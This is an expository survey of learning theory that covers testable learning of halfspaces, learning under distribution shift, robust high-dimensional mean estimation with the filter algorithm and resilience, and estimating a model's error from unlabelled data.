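Useless methods could meet several of the guarantees for prediction sets and forecasts, because those guarantees had to hold on any data. Another option is to keep an assumption, check it against the data, and refuse to answer when the check fails. Theorists have developed this idea furthest for linear classifiers. A linear classifier takes an input x with n features and predicts 1 if w·x is above t and −1 otherwise, where w is a list of n weights and t is a threshold. Theorists also call it a halfspace, because all the inputs it labels 1 lie on one side of a flat boundary.

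The aim is agnostic learning, which here means coming within ε of the accuracy of the best halfspace, even if no halfspace is perfect. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) note in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that, after decades of work, no known algorithm does this for every distribution without taking time exponential in n, the number of features. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with independent normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, the time needed falls to about n^(1/ε²), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a fixed ε this is polynomial in n, which theorists count as efficient, but it can still be very slow. With ε = 0.1 the exponent is 100, and n^100 falls below 2^n only when n reaches about 1,000, where both are around 10^300.

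No finite sample can verify that inputs are Gaussian. Suppose someone lists a billion points drawn from a Gaussian, then picks points at random from the list. The distribution of these picks is as far from Gaussian as possible, because the listed points have total probability zero under a Gaussian. Yet a sample of 1,000 picks will almost certainly contain no repeats and look exactly Gaussian, as with the pool of examples in Müller and colleagues' proof. The same is true of a larger sample if the list is long enough. For n yes-or-no features, it is possible to check that all combinations are equally likely, but this takes about 2^(n/2) examples, or 10^15 for 100 features.

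### Two conditions

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's solution, testable learning, leaves the question of whether the inputs are Gaussian unanswered. The algorithm receives i.i.d. labelled examples and either returns a classifier or refuses. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: whatever the distribution, if the algorithm returns a classifier, its risk is at most ε above that of the best halfspace.
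- Completeness: if the inputs are Gaussian, the algorithm returns a classifier.

An algorithm that always refuses is sound, and one that always returns "everything is positive" is complete, but neither meets both conditions.

A simpler check is to measure the classifier's error on fresh examples. In the realizable case, a low measured error is enough, because the best possible error is 0. In the agnostic case, the best possible error is unknown. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the measured error is 25%. If every halfspace errs at least 24% of the time, the algorithm should return its classifier. But if some halfspace is almost perfect and the algorithm missed it because the inputs weren't Gaussian, it should not return one. The measured error can't distinguish these cases. A benchmark score has the same limitation, since it gives a system's error rate but not how much of the error was avoidable.

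### Why it is enough to test moments

A moment is the average of a product of features, and its degree is the number of factors. For a standard Gaussian, x₁ averages 0, x₁² and x₁²x₂² both average 1, and x₁⁴ averages 3. The tester computes all the sample's moments up to some degree and rejects the sample if any moment is too far from its Gaussian value.

To see why this is enough, start with the learner. It fits a polynomial p of limited degree to the labels, which are 1 or −1, by minimizing the average distance |p(x) − y|. Suppose the best halfspace has error rate opt, and some such polynomial is within ε of it on average. The halfspace's prediction is at distance 2 from the label when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average distance from the labels is 2·opt, and the polynomial's is at most 2·opt + ε. The fitted polynomial does at least as well, apart from sampling error.

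The learner then predicts 1 wherever p(x) exceeds a cutoff. If it drew the cutoff at random between −1 and 1, it would misclassify x with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. Some cutoff therefore has an error rate of at most opt + ε/2.

The only fact the argument uses about the distribution is that low-degree polynomials come close to every halfspace on average. A halfspace jumps from −1 to 1 at its boundary. A polynomial can approximate this jump well except very near the boundary, because it is continuous, and very far away, because it grows without limit. These errors matter little if few inputs lie in either region.

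Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that moments close to the Gaussian ones ensure both. The proof for distant inputs is easy. For any direction v of length 1, (v·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of products of four features, so the moments of degree 4 determine its average, which is 3 for a Gaussian. If an input lies 10 or more units out along v, (v·x)⁴ is at least 10,000, so with an average of 3, at most 0.03% of inputs can lie that far out. The proof for inputs near the boundary is harder and uses higher moments.

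When n and the degree are small, the list of a billion points will usually pass this kind of test. It should, because halfspaces are then about as easy to learn on the list as on truly Gaussian inputs.

The original tester and learner take time n^(1/ε⁴), again apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. A follow-up paper reduced this to n^(1/ε²), the same as for a learner that relies on the assumption without testing it, so by this measure the test adds almost nothing to the running time. However, for ε = 0.1 the original tester checks moments up to degree about 281,000, which no computer could do. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) and *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) study faster methods. The method in the first runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, but its guarantee is weaker. For example, if the guarantee allows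 three times the best error and the best halfspace is wrong 10% of the time, the learner may be wrong 30% of the time.

### Classes that are expensive to test

Testing the Gaussian assumption can make learning much slower, as it does for convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. When the inputs are trusted to be Gaussian, a known algorithm learns convex sets in time n^(√n/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any testable learner needs time exponential in n.

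Their proof uses a list of Gaussian points like the one above. In many dimensions, hardly any point on the list lies between the others, so for almost any subset of the points, some convex set contains that subset and none of the rest. The labels seen so far then give no information about the labels of the remaining points, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. But until points repeat, the sample looks Gaussian, so the learner has to answer. The list can be exponentially long, so a sound learner needs an exponentially large sample. Halfspaces avoid this problem because their VC dimension is only n + 1.

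The same gap appears for monotone functions of n yes-or-no features, in which changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns a positive label negative. If we count only the dependence on n, a learner that assumes uniform inputs needs about 2^√n steps, and a testable learner needs about 2^n. For 100 features, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with 10^30.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a general account of what a testable learner has to check. It defines the distance between two distributions P and Q relative to a class F as the largest difference, over all f in F, between the probability that f(x) = 1 under P and under Q. If F contains every function, no finite sample can test whether this distance from a Gaussian is small. If F has VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε² is enough. For halfspaces with 100 features and ε =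 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

They also show that any testable learner can be used to measure this distance. The learner is run on an equal mix of examples from P, labeled 1, and examples from a Gaussian, labeled 0. If it rejects the data, P isn't Gaussian. Otherwise its error rate gives the distance, because the best rule in F has an error rate of (1 − distance)/2. At a distance of 0.2, the best rule errs 40% of the time.

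### Testing the noise

Agnostic learning allows an adversary to decide which labels are wrong. In the milder Massart noise model, some halfspace gives the true labels, and each label is flipped at random with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds a limit η below 1/2. If the inputs are also Gaussian and the boundary passes through the origin, a learner can come within ε of the best halfspace's error in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) showed how to test the noise and Gaussian assumptions together in polynomial time.

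The tester starts with a candidate halfspace from any suitable learner and must certify that no rival is much better. A rival can gain only where the two disagree and the candidate is wrong. For Gaussian inputs, two halfspaces whose boundaries meet at 18 degrees disagree on 10% of points. Checking every rival separately would take exponential time, so the tester cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and checks a few moments in each strip. These checks certify, for all rivals at once, how much each disagrees with the candidate, to within about 1% of that amount plus a small constant. A related check works on part of a Gaussian sample, which matters because Massart noise can flip labels more often in some regions than in others.

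The limit η must be below 1/2. If η equals 1/2, the assumption also covers data in which every label is a coin toss. Learning from such data is trivial, because every classifier errs half the time, but a testable learner would have to certify that no halfspace does better than 50%. Goel and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that this takes more than polynomial time, because no fast algorithm can reliably tell labels with a faint linear pattern from random ones.

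Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, extended the method to boundaries that don't pass through the origin. The running time is slightly more than polynomial, as it is without testing. They also found that the extra time needed for testing grows with the noise. The exponent of n is of order 1/β², where β = 1 − 2η. The value of 1/β² is 25 if up to 40% of labels may flip and 100 if up to 45% may. They prove that a testable learner cannot avoid this exponent, up to logarithmic factors, if it uses the data only to estimate averages, as most known methods do.

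### New data from another source

Testable learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops this assumption. Suppose one hospital has its patients' measurements and diagnoses, and a second has only measurements. The algorithm sees both data sets and either returns a classifier that works at the second hospital or refuses. It must not refuse if the measurements at the two hospitals have the same distribution. Even the realizable case is difficult, because the algorithm has no labelled data from the second hospital on which to test its classifier.

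When the boundary passes through the origin and the training inputs are Gaussian, the training examples determine the boundary so closely that only inputs in a thin wedge around it have uncertain labels. The algorithm counts how many of the second hospital's patients fall in the wedge and refuses if there are too many. Other boundaries also require a test of moments, and the running time rises to n^(log(1/ε)), up to a constant in the exponent. The running time is again exponential for convex sets and monotone functions.

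If no halfspace is perfect, the guarantee depends on λ, the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single halfspace can achieve. The classifier's error at the second hospital is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose the patients are alike but the second hospital labels ill patients "healthy" and healthy patients "ill". A test that uses only inputs can't detect this change in what the labels mean. The inputs match, so the algorithm has to answer, and a classifier that was perfect at the first hospital is wrong about every patient at the second. In this case λ is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

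### Asking for labels

Some learners can request the label of any input, which is called a membership query. Queries help greatly when the inputs really are uniform. Suppose a label depends on only 10 of 100 yes-or-no features. Ignoring constants in the exponents, a learner with queries needs on the order of 2^10 steps times a polynomial in 100, while learners that only estimate averages from samples need at least on the order of 100^10.

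Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, show that this advantage largely disappears once the learner has to be trustworthy on all distributions. Suppose that someone has uniform inputs whose labels either are coin tosses or follow a rule in the class, and wants to know which. This person can't make queries but has a testable learner that needs them. The procedure, in a simplified form, is as follows:

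1. Invent a random labelling f, and use it to answer the learner's queries.
2. Keep only the examples whose real label agrees with f, and give those to the learner.
3. If the learner refuses or returns an accurate classifier, conclude that there is a rule. Otherwise conclude that the labels are coin tosses.

If the labels are coin tosses, each example survives with probability 1/2 whatever its input. The surviving inputs are therefore still uniform, so the learner must return a classifier, which is right only about half the time. If there is a rule, the rule agrees with f on every surviving example, so a sound learner must either refuse or return an accurate classifier. The procedure works even though the invented answers contain no information about the real labels.

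A more general version of this task is known to be enough for agnostic learning. A fast testable learner with queries would therefore give an almost equally fast learner without queries for the case where the distribution is trusted. Lange and Qiao conjecture that it would also give a fast testable learner without queries. Queries are also useful for returning an actual halfspace. Bun and colleagues use them to obtain a testable learner that does this, whereas the polynomial method returns a thresholded polynomial.

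### Checking for a linear rule without learning it

Before training a linear classifier, someone may want to know whether any linear classifier fits the data. If checking takes fewer examples than learning, it can save a wasted effort. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, study this problem with three possible outputs: accept, reject and refuse. With probability at least 3/4, the tester must meet these conditions:

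- If the labels follow a halfspace exactly, it accepts or refuses.
- If every halfspace errs more than ε of the time, it rejects or refuses.
- If the inputs are Gaussian, it doesn't refuse.

The first two conditions apply to every distribution, so a user can trust an answer without trusting the assumption. The table gives the number of labels for a million features, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

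| Gaussian assumption | Random examples only | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1,000 (√n) | a constant |
| Tested, with refusal | at least 10,000 (n^(2/3)) | at most 10,000 (n^(2/3)) |
| Dropped | 1,000,000 (n) | 1,000,000 (n) |

Without the assumption, testing takes about as many resources as learning, so there is no point in testing first. When queries are available, letting the algorithm refuse recovers much of the reduction in resources that the assumption provided.

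The tester with queries measures the distance from an input to the boundary in two ways. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and projects the input onto it. It also queries random points around the input and counts how many have the same label. If 84% do, a straight boundary must be one unit away. The two distances agree everywhere if the labels follow a halfspace. If every halfspace mislabels more than a fraction ε of inputs, the average squared difference between the distances is at least of order ε³, provided that not too many inputs appear to lie near the boundary. The tester can check this condition.

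The n^(2/3) comes from the first measurement. With m queries, the estimate of the direction is so rough that the tester's final average has a variance of about n²/m³. For n = 1,000,000, the variance is about 1,000 with a thousand queries and about 1 with n^(2/3) = 10,000 queries. A large enough constant multiple of 10,000 makes it as small as necessary. The tester must also check that few inputs lie too far out, because those could inflate the variance.

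The full bound is n^(2/3)/ε^38, and Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponent 38. With a million features and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10^42 queries, while learning the halfspace outright takes on the order of ten million examples. The theorem therefore describes how the number of queries grows with n, but doesn't reduce the number needed in practice.

These bounds may change soon. Chen and colleagues gave a nearly finished draft to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to improve the results. The output included two claims, which they haven't verified and present as conjectures. The first is that testing from random examples requires order n examples, which would remove any advantage over learning. The second is that order log n queries are enough if each query can depend on earlier answers.

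A companion paper, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues' *Testable Testing* (2026), applies the same definition to other classes. Allowing refusal helps far more for some of them than for halfspaces. For rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values, order log n random examples are enough with refusal, while order n are necessary without it. Ignoring constants, that is about 20 examples instead of a million when there are a million features. Refusal helps much less for monotone functions. About √n queries are enough when the inputs are trusted to be uniform, but with refusal the number is at least of order 2^(n^(1/4)), which is more than three billion for a million features, again ignoring constants.

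### A small change in one direction

The tester that needs only √n examples averages y·x, the label times the input, and measures the squared length of the result. With Gaussian inputs and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, halfspaces give the largest possible value, about 0.64. Random label errors reduce this value, and the tester rejects if it is too low.

Chen and colleagues found that a slight change in the inputs defeats this test. In one example, the inputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.1 in one hidden direction and 1 in all others. The labels follow a halfspace perpendicular to that direction, with random errors that are most common near the boundary. The extra spread raises the squared length and the errors lower it. When about 14% of the labels are wrong, the two effects cancel and the value is 0.64, the same as for a perfect halfspace with standard Gaussian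 inputs.

Looking for the hidden direction first doesn't help, because detecting it in the inputs takes order n examples, or a million in the case above. Chen and colleagues prove that no test based on fewer than order n^(2/3) random examples can distinguish the two situations. This holds even if the inputs are known to be Gaussian, as long as their variance could be slightly above 1 in some directions. Reducing the number of examples from order n^(2/3) to √n therefore depends on knowing the covariance almost exactly, which a user of real data is unlikely to do.

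### Refusal on real data

Completeness guarantees an answer only when the assumption holds exactly, and real inputs are almost never Gaussian. A yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or −1 has a fourth moment of 1, whereas a standard Gaussian feature has a fourth moment of 3. A tester that checks fourth moments precisely will therefore reject any data set with such a feature, even if a linear classifier would work well on it. Testers exist for uniform yes-or-no features, but a typical medical record contains both yes-or-no and continuous features, many of which depend on each other.

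*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses part of the problem. An ordinary tester may refuse when the inputs differ slightly from the target distribution, while a tolerant one has to answer when they are moderately close. This makes refusal less likely on nearly Gaussian data, but not on data that resemble no standard distribution. No theorem can establish how often a tester will refuse on hospital records or email. Finding out would require running it on a collection of real data sets, which amounts to using a benchmark.

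Refusal does less harm if there is another algorithm to try. Goel and colleagues suggest running their fast algorithm first and, if it refuses, switching to a slower one with weaker assumptions. A refusal then only adds computing time, and any answer has the same guarantee that the slower algorithm would have given.

An algorithm can also reject individual inputs instead of a whole data set. Rejectron, an algorithm from 2020, takes labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and returns a classifier and a region outside which the classifier abstains. It is designed to make few errors inside the region and seldom abstain on inputs like the training data. For example, a spam filter could classify ordinary mail and set aside only the strange messages. Klivans and colleagues show that any such method also gives a testable learner for distribution shift, but the known general constructions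 rely on distribution-free learners that probably take more than polynomial time even for simple classes. Rejectron was also the main motivation for the statistical test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

### Comparing a learner with what it could certify

A learner never has to refuse if theorists change the standard it is compared against. The most ambitious standard is to do nearly as well as a learner that already knows the distribution of the inputs. Earlier work showed that this is impossible for some classes. On those classes, a learner that doesn't know the distribution can do hardly better than guessing, even though one that knows it soon makes few errors.

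*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) traces the failure to distributions that look alike in a sample but require different predictions. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs, and every rule in the class gives the same label to all but at most 100 of them. If the inputs are uniform, a learner that sees one labelled example and predicts that label everywhere has an expected error of at most about 2%. But the same method may do badly if the exceptional inputs come up more often than the rest. Ruling this out takes on the order of 100 unlabelled inputs, the square root of 10,000. With fewer, nobody can certify the low error, even when the inputs are uniform.

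Dughmi and Pour therefore compare a learner only with the best error rate that someone could certify from unlabelled inputs. The comparison may use a method designed for each distribution, but the certificate must also be valid, on average, under every other distribution. In the realizable case, an existing algorithm, the one-inclusion graph learner, matches this error rate for all distributions, up to a constant factor. However, it needs roughly the square of the number of examples, so it may need 10,000 examples to match what is certifiable with 100. They prove that no learner can do much better in general.

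This learner always answers, but it needs extra examples because it doesn't know the distribution. Ruling out some distributions can make the certifiable error impossible to match, although in an ordinary worst-case guarantee it can only help the learner. The difference arises because with fewer distributions to guard against, lower error rates become certifiable, and the learner then has to match them.

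## Estimating a mean from partly corrupted data

A few bad examples can cause a tester to return no answer. Robust statistics instead makes a mild assumption about most of the data and lets an adversary choose the rest arbitrarily. The basic task is to estimate a mean. Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), is largely about problems of this kind.

The usual model starts with n i.i.d. examples from an unknown distribution. An adversary inspects them and replaces up to a fraction ε with points of its choice, without marking the changes. Peter Huber's older model is milder, because the adversary adds bad points without seeing the good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, contrast this setting, where only the clean data count, with agnostic learning, where the learner has to fit all the data, including wrong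 labels.

Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution and the adversary moves a random 5% of them to 1,000. The average shifts by about 50. The median shifts by only 0.066, and it would shift no further if the bad points were at a billion. The adversary can shift the median by at most 0.126, which it can do by moving the lowest 5% instead of a random 5%.

The median does much worse in high dimensions. An obvious extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. With 10,000 coordinates, the same bad points can shift every median by 0.066, for a total distance of 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6.

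Discarding suspicious points first doesn't help much. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point typically lies about 100 from the mean, because its squared deviation in each coordinate averages 1. The adversary can place its points exactly 1 above the mean in every coordinate. Each of them is then also 100 from the mean and has no unusual coordinate, but together they move the average by 5. The coordinate-wise median does worse here than the plain average, with an error of 6.6.

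John Tukey's version of the median uses every direction, not only the coordinate axes. For Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

### The filter algorithm

The bad points in the last example are easy to detect as a group if we project all the data onto the diagonal, the direction in which every coordinate increases equally. The clean points have a variance of 1 in this direction, but every bad point is at 100, so the variance of the whole data set is about 476.

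An adversary cannot shift the average far without also raising the variance. To move the average by δ, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points must place them at an average distance of δ/ε from the true mean in the direction of the shift. This adds at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.05, moving the average by 1 adds about 20 to a variance that should be 1. Bad points scattered in random directions may be impossible to identify, but their effects on the average largely cancel out.

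Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors based an algorithm on this fact in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another fast method, whose error grows slowly with the dimension. The filter, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, present it, works like this:

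1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of that matrix.
3. If the variance in this direction is about what clean data would have, output the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto this direction and find a distance from the centre beyond which there are far more points than clean data would produce.
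5. Remove the points beyond that distance and go back to step 1.

In the example, the average along the diagonal is 5. Almost no clean points lie more than 10 from it, and every bad point lies 95 away, so one pass removes all the bad points. A cleverer adversary places its points closer to the average, where the cutoff also removes some clean points. The algorithm still works as long as it removes more bad points than clean ones.

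Sometimes the only assumption is that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Clean data may then include a few very distant points, so no fixed cutoff is safe. The algorithm instead draws the cutoff at random, with odds chosen so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance from the centre. When the variance of the corrupted data is well above 1, the bad points account for most of the squared distance, so on average the algorithm removes more bad points than good ones. With high probability, it removes at most a constant multiple of εn points in total.

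### Error rates

The table shows how the smallest possible error, up to constant factors, depends on what we assume about the clean data. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction thin out at least as fast as those of a normal distribution.

| Assumption about the clean data | Error | With ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
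| Variance 1 in every direction, sub-Gaussian | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, Gaussian | ε | 0.05 |

Polynomial-time algorithms achieve the first three rates. For Gaussian data the filter achieves the third rate, which is slightly worse than the best possible.

None of these errors grows with the number of dimensions. To shift the estimated mean, the bad points must line up in the direction of the shift, and the filter finds that direction. How far they can shift the mean without being detected depends on the tails along that one direction, which are the same in 10 dimensions as in 10,000. The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, accumulates an error in each of the 10,000 coordinates, each too small to notice. The required sample size does grow with the dimension d. For sub-Gaussian data it is of order d/ε², or four million points in the example, because even the average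 of n clean points has an error of about √(d/n).

More data cannot reduce the error below the rates in the table. Suppose every observed value is 0. The clean values may all have been 0, or 5% of them may have been 4.47 before the adversary changed those to 0. In the second case, the clean distribution has a mean of 0.22 and a variance of 0.95. Both cases satisfy the assumption in the first row, so any estimate is off by at least 0.11 in one of them. The data may retain more information if the adversary is weaker. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) gives an algorithm that reaches any desired accuracy under one restriction on the adversary. However, its sample size grows exponentially with the inverse square of the error, and its running time is exponential in d.

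If nothing limits the variance, the missing 5% of the values could all have been a billion, which would put the true mean at about 50 million. Every method then has unbounded worst-case error, so every method is again trivially worst-case optimal.

### Resilience

What makes the mean unrecoverable in these examples is that deleting a few clean points changes it a great deal. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, showed that ruling this out is enough. They call a set S of points (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if

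‖mean(T) − μ‖ ≤ σ for every subset T of S with at least (1 − ε)|S| points.

Suppose an adversary adds 50 points to a resilient set S of 950 clean ones. The statistician searches the 1,000 points for any equally resilient set S′ of 950 and outputs its mean. S′ may contain bad points, but it shares at least 900 points with S, which is 94.7% of each set. If deleting up to 5.3% of the points in either set leaves a mean within σ of that set's centre, then the mean of the shared points is within σ of both centres, so the centres are at most 2σ apart.

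For standard normal data, the most harmful deletion cuts off the lowest 5.3% along some direction, which moves the mean by 0.113. With enough data, the error is therefore at most about 0.23 in any number of dimensions.

The search takes exponential time because there are so many subsets to try. A bound on the variance is faster to check, and it implies resilience. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, deleting a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by at most order σ√ε. The filter relies on a stronger condition, stability, which also limits how much deletions can change the variance.

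Resilience also applies to other estimates, such as how common each category of item is when many contributors each supply k items. If each contributor is either entirely honest or entirely dishonest, the error is √k times smaller than if the items arrived separately, or ten times smaller when k is 100.

### When half the data are bad

Once half the points are corrupted, no method can recover the mean. The adversary can add a copy of the clean points, shifted by any distance, and nothing in the data distinguishes the copy from the original.

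Methods like the filter fail at lower levels of corruption. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, study versions that reduce the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. Their guarantees require a corrupted share below one third, and they found the same threshold in numerical experiments with four such methods. Earlier work had shown that when the share is one third or more, a procedure of this type can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones.

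If only 10% of the data are clean, the adversary can create ten equally plausible groups. The statistician then cannot give a single reliable answer, but can give a short list that contains a good one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) introduced this goal, called list-decodable learning. Resilience is again sufficient. If α is the clean share, the statistician covers the data with at most 2/α nearly disjoint resilient sets and lists their means. At least one set must overlap substantially with the clean points. For α = 10%, the list has at most 20 entries, and one picked at random is good with a probability of at least 5%. If the clean data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, a good entry is within order σ/√α of the true mean, which is about 3.2σ for α = 10%, ignoring constants. Someone who can verify a few clean examples may be able to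 tell which entry is good.

A longer list can contain a more accurate estimate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), if a share α of the data is clean and comes from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a list of about exp(ln²(1/α)/r²) entries is enough to include one within r of the true mean, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and 10% of the data is clean, about 200 entries are enough for r = 1 and 1.6 billion for r = 0.5. The list's length doesn't depend on the dimension, but the algorithm's running time does.

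### Checking the assumption

All these guarantees assume something about the clean points, which the statistician never sees in full. Step 3 of the filter checks the variance of the remaining points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if this variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the average of those points is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean, where δ measures how stable the clean data are. This bound is a useful certificate, but δ must still be assumed. For example, if every observed value is 0, the data pass any variance check, regardless of what the adversary removed.

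By the overlap argument, the error is at most the resilience bound of the chosen set S′ plus that of the clean set S. The statistician can verify the bound for S′ but must assume the one for S. Testable learners avoid this difficulty because their examples come directly from the distribution in question.

Even S′ is hard to check beyond its variance. Better rates require bounds on higher moments, which are the averages of (v·(x − μ))^m for every unit vector v. For m = 2, the top eigenvector gives the largest value, but for m = 4 and above, researchers believe that no fast algorithm can even approximate the largest value in every case.

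A sum-of-squares certificate can replace this search. Take two independent coordinates that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment in direction v is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴. To show that it never exceeds 3‖v‖⁴, the value for a standard Gaussian, subtract:

3(v₁² + v₂²)² − (v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴) = 2(v₁²)² + 2(v₂²)².

The right side is a sum of squares, so one line of algebra shows that it can't be negative in any direction. For a fixed m, a computer can search for such certificates in polynomial time.

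Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates of this kind for all even m, with bounds of the right order. Many specialists had expected some sub-Gaussian distributions to have none, because under a standard hardness conjecture, bounds on any fixed number of moments don't guarantee a certificate even for the fourth moment. That result doesn't apply to sub-Gaussian distributions, because their definition bounds moments of every order.

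The theorem helps when the covariance is unknown. If a direction's natural variance could be anything up to 1, 5% corruption can raise it from 0.5 to 1 unnoticed and shift the average by about √(0.5 × 0.05) = 0.16. The filter's error is then of order √ε even if the data are sub-Gaussian. An algorithm that searches for points with certified mth moments reduces the error to order ε^(1−1/m). With 1% corruption and m = 4, that is 0.03 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The algorithm needs a sample size polynomial in d^m, and d^m is 100 million when d = 100 and m = 4. Lower bounds for broad types of algorithm suggest that this kind of growth in sample size is unavoidable.

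Oliveira and colleagues remove the need to know how many moments are bounded. Their methods achieve the best rate without this knowledge if the covariance is known or the variance is equal in all directions. Otherwise an error of order √ε remains. The user still has to supply an estimate of ε. Users also want to know how far off an answer may be, but *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that there is much less research on confidence sets for corrupted data than on estimation.

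### Tests on synthetic and real data

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested the filter on up to 400,000 Gaussian data points in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 10% of the points corrupted. Its error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean points. The errors of the plain average, simple pruning and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) all grew with the dimension.

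A test on real data used genetic records of about 1,400 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. An earlier study had found that the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding a small number of bad points destroyed the map, and a version of the filter for covariances largely restored it. The filter also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data. A guarantee about the whole data set allows errors concentrated in a small group, just as a PAC guarantee allows a spam filter to fail on all Welsh mail if such mail is rare.

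With the unaltered theoretical cutoffs, the filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so the cutoffs were adjusted until the filter discarded roughly a fraction ε of the points.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) uses much smaller samples. One test has 1,000 pictures, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a neural network, with cats as the clean data and dogs as the outliers. At 10% corruption, the theoretical sample size, of order d/ε², would require about 205,000 pictures. In another experiment with 10% corruption, only two methods clearly beat the plain average, even when the examples far outnumbered the dimensions. Both came close to the average of the clean points. One was the median of means, which averages the data in groups and takes a median of those averages.

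## Estimating a model's error without labels

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have measurements for thousands of its own patients but no confirmed diagnoses. It still needs to know how often the model will be wrong about them. Testable learners can help only with simple classifiers and convenient training distributions. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, wanted a method that would work however the model was trained and however much the new data differed from the training data. Steinhardt mentioned this method in the 2021 exchange.

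The task is to estimate the risk of a fixed model on a new distribution from a sample of inputs alone. This is impossible without assumptions. If the model calls 30 patients in 100 ill, it may be right about all 30 or wrong about all 30, and the unlabelled data are the same either way. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the problem remains even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new distribution of inputs. Unless the classifier is restricted, its accuracy can be estimated only if the assumptions about how the distribution changed determine the probability of each label for each new input. No single method therefore works for every kind of change.

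The usual assumption is covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Suppose a model errs on 20% of patients over 70 and 5% of the rest. If the over-70s make up 10% of patients at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, reweighting the old results raises the estimated error from 6.5% to 12.5%. Reweighting requires old results for every kind of patient the new hospital treats, and it gives the wrong answer if the same measurements now indicate a different diagnosis.

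### Three views of each case

Steinhardt and Liang drop the covariate shift assumption and assume instead that the input has three parts, or views, which are independent given the label. For a patient, these might be a blood test, a scan and a questionnaire. Among ill patients, a misleading blood test must not change the chance of a misleading scan, and the same must hold among healthy ones. The loss also has to split into a term that depends only on the input and one term for each view. This is true, for example, of a model that runs a separate neural network on each view, adds up the outputs and uses the log loss.

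The simplest case is one in which each view votes for a class. Let π_j be the share of cases in class j, and let M_v(i, j) be the probability that view v votes for class i when the true class is j. By independence, the probability that the three views vote for classes a, b and c is

P(a, b, c) = Σ_j π_j M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j).

Computing the left side requires no labels, only counts of how often each combination of votes occurs. For other losses, averages of products of the views' scores replace the vote counts. Steinhardt and Liang call the resulting equations moment equations.

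With ten classes, the left side is a 10 × 10 × 10 table. Tensor decomposition splits it into a sum of ten simpler tables, one for each class, each the product of three lists of numbers. There is only one such split if the classes produce sufficiently different votes, whereas the two-dimensional table from only two views could be split in many ways. The lists give π and the matrices M_v, from which the risk can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

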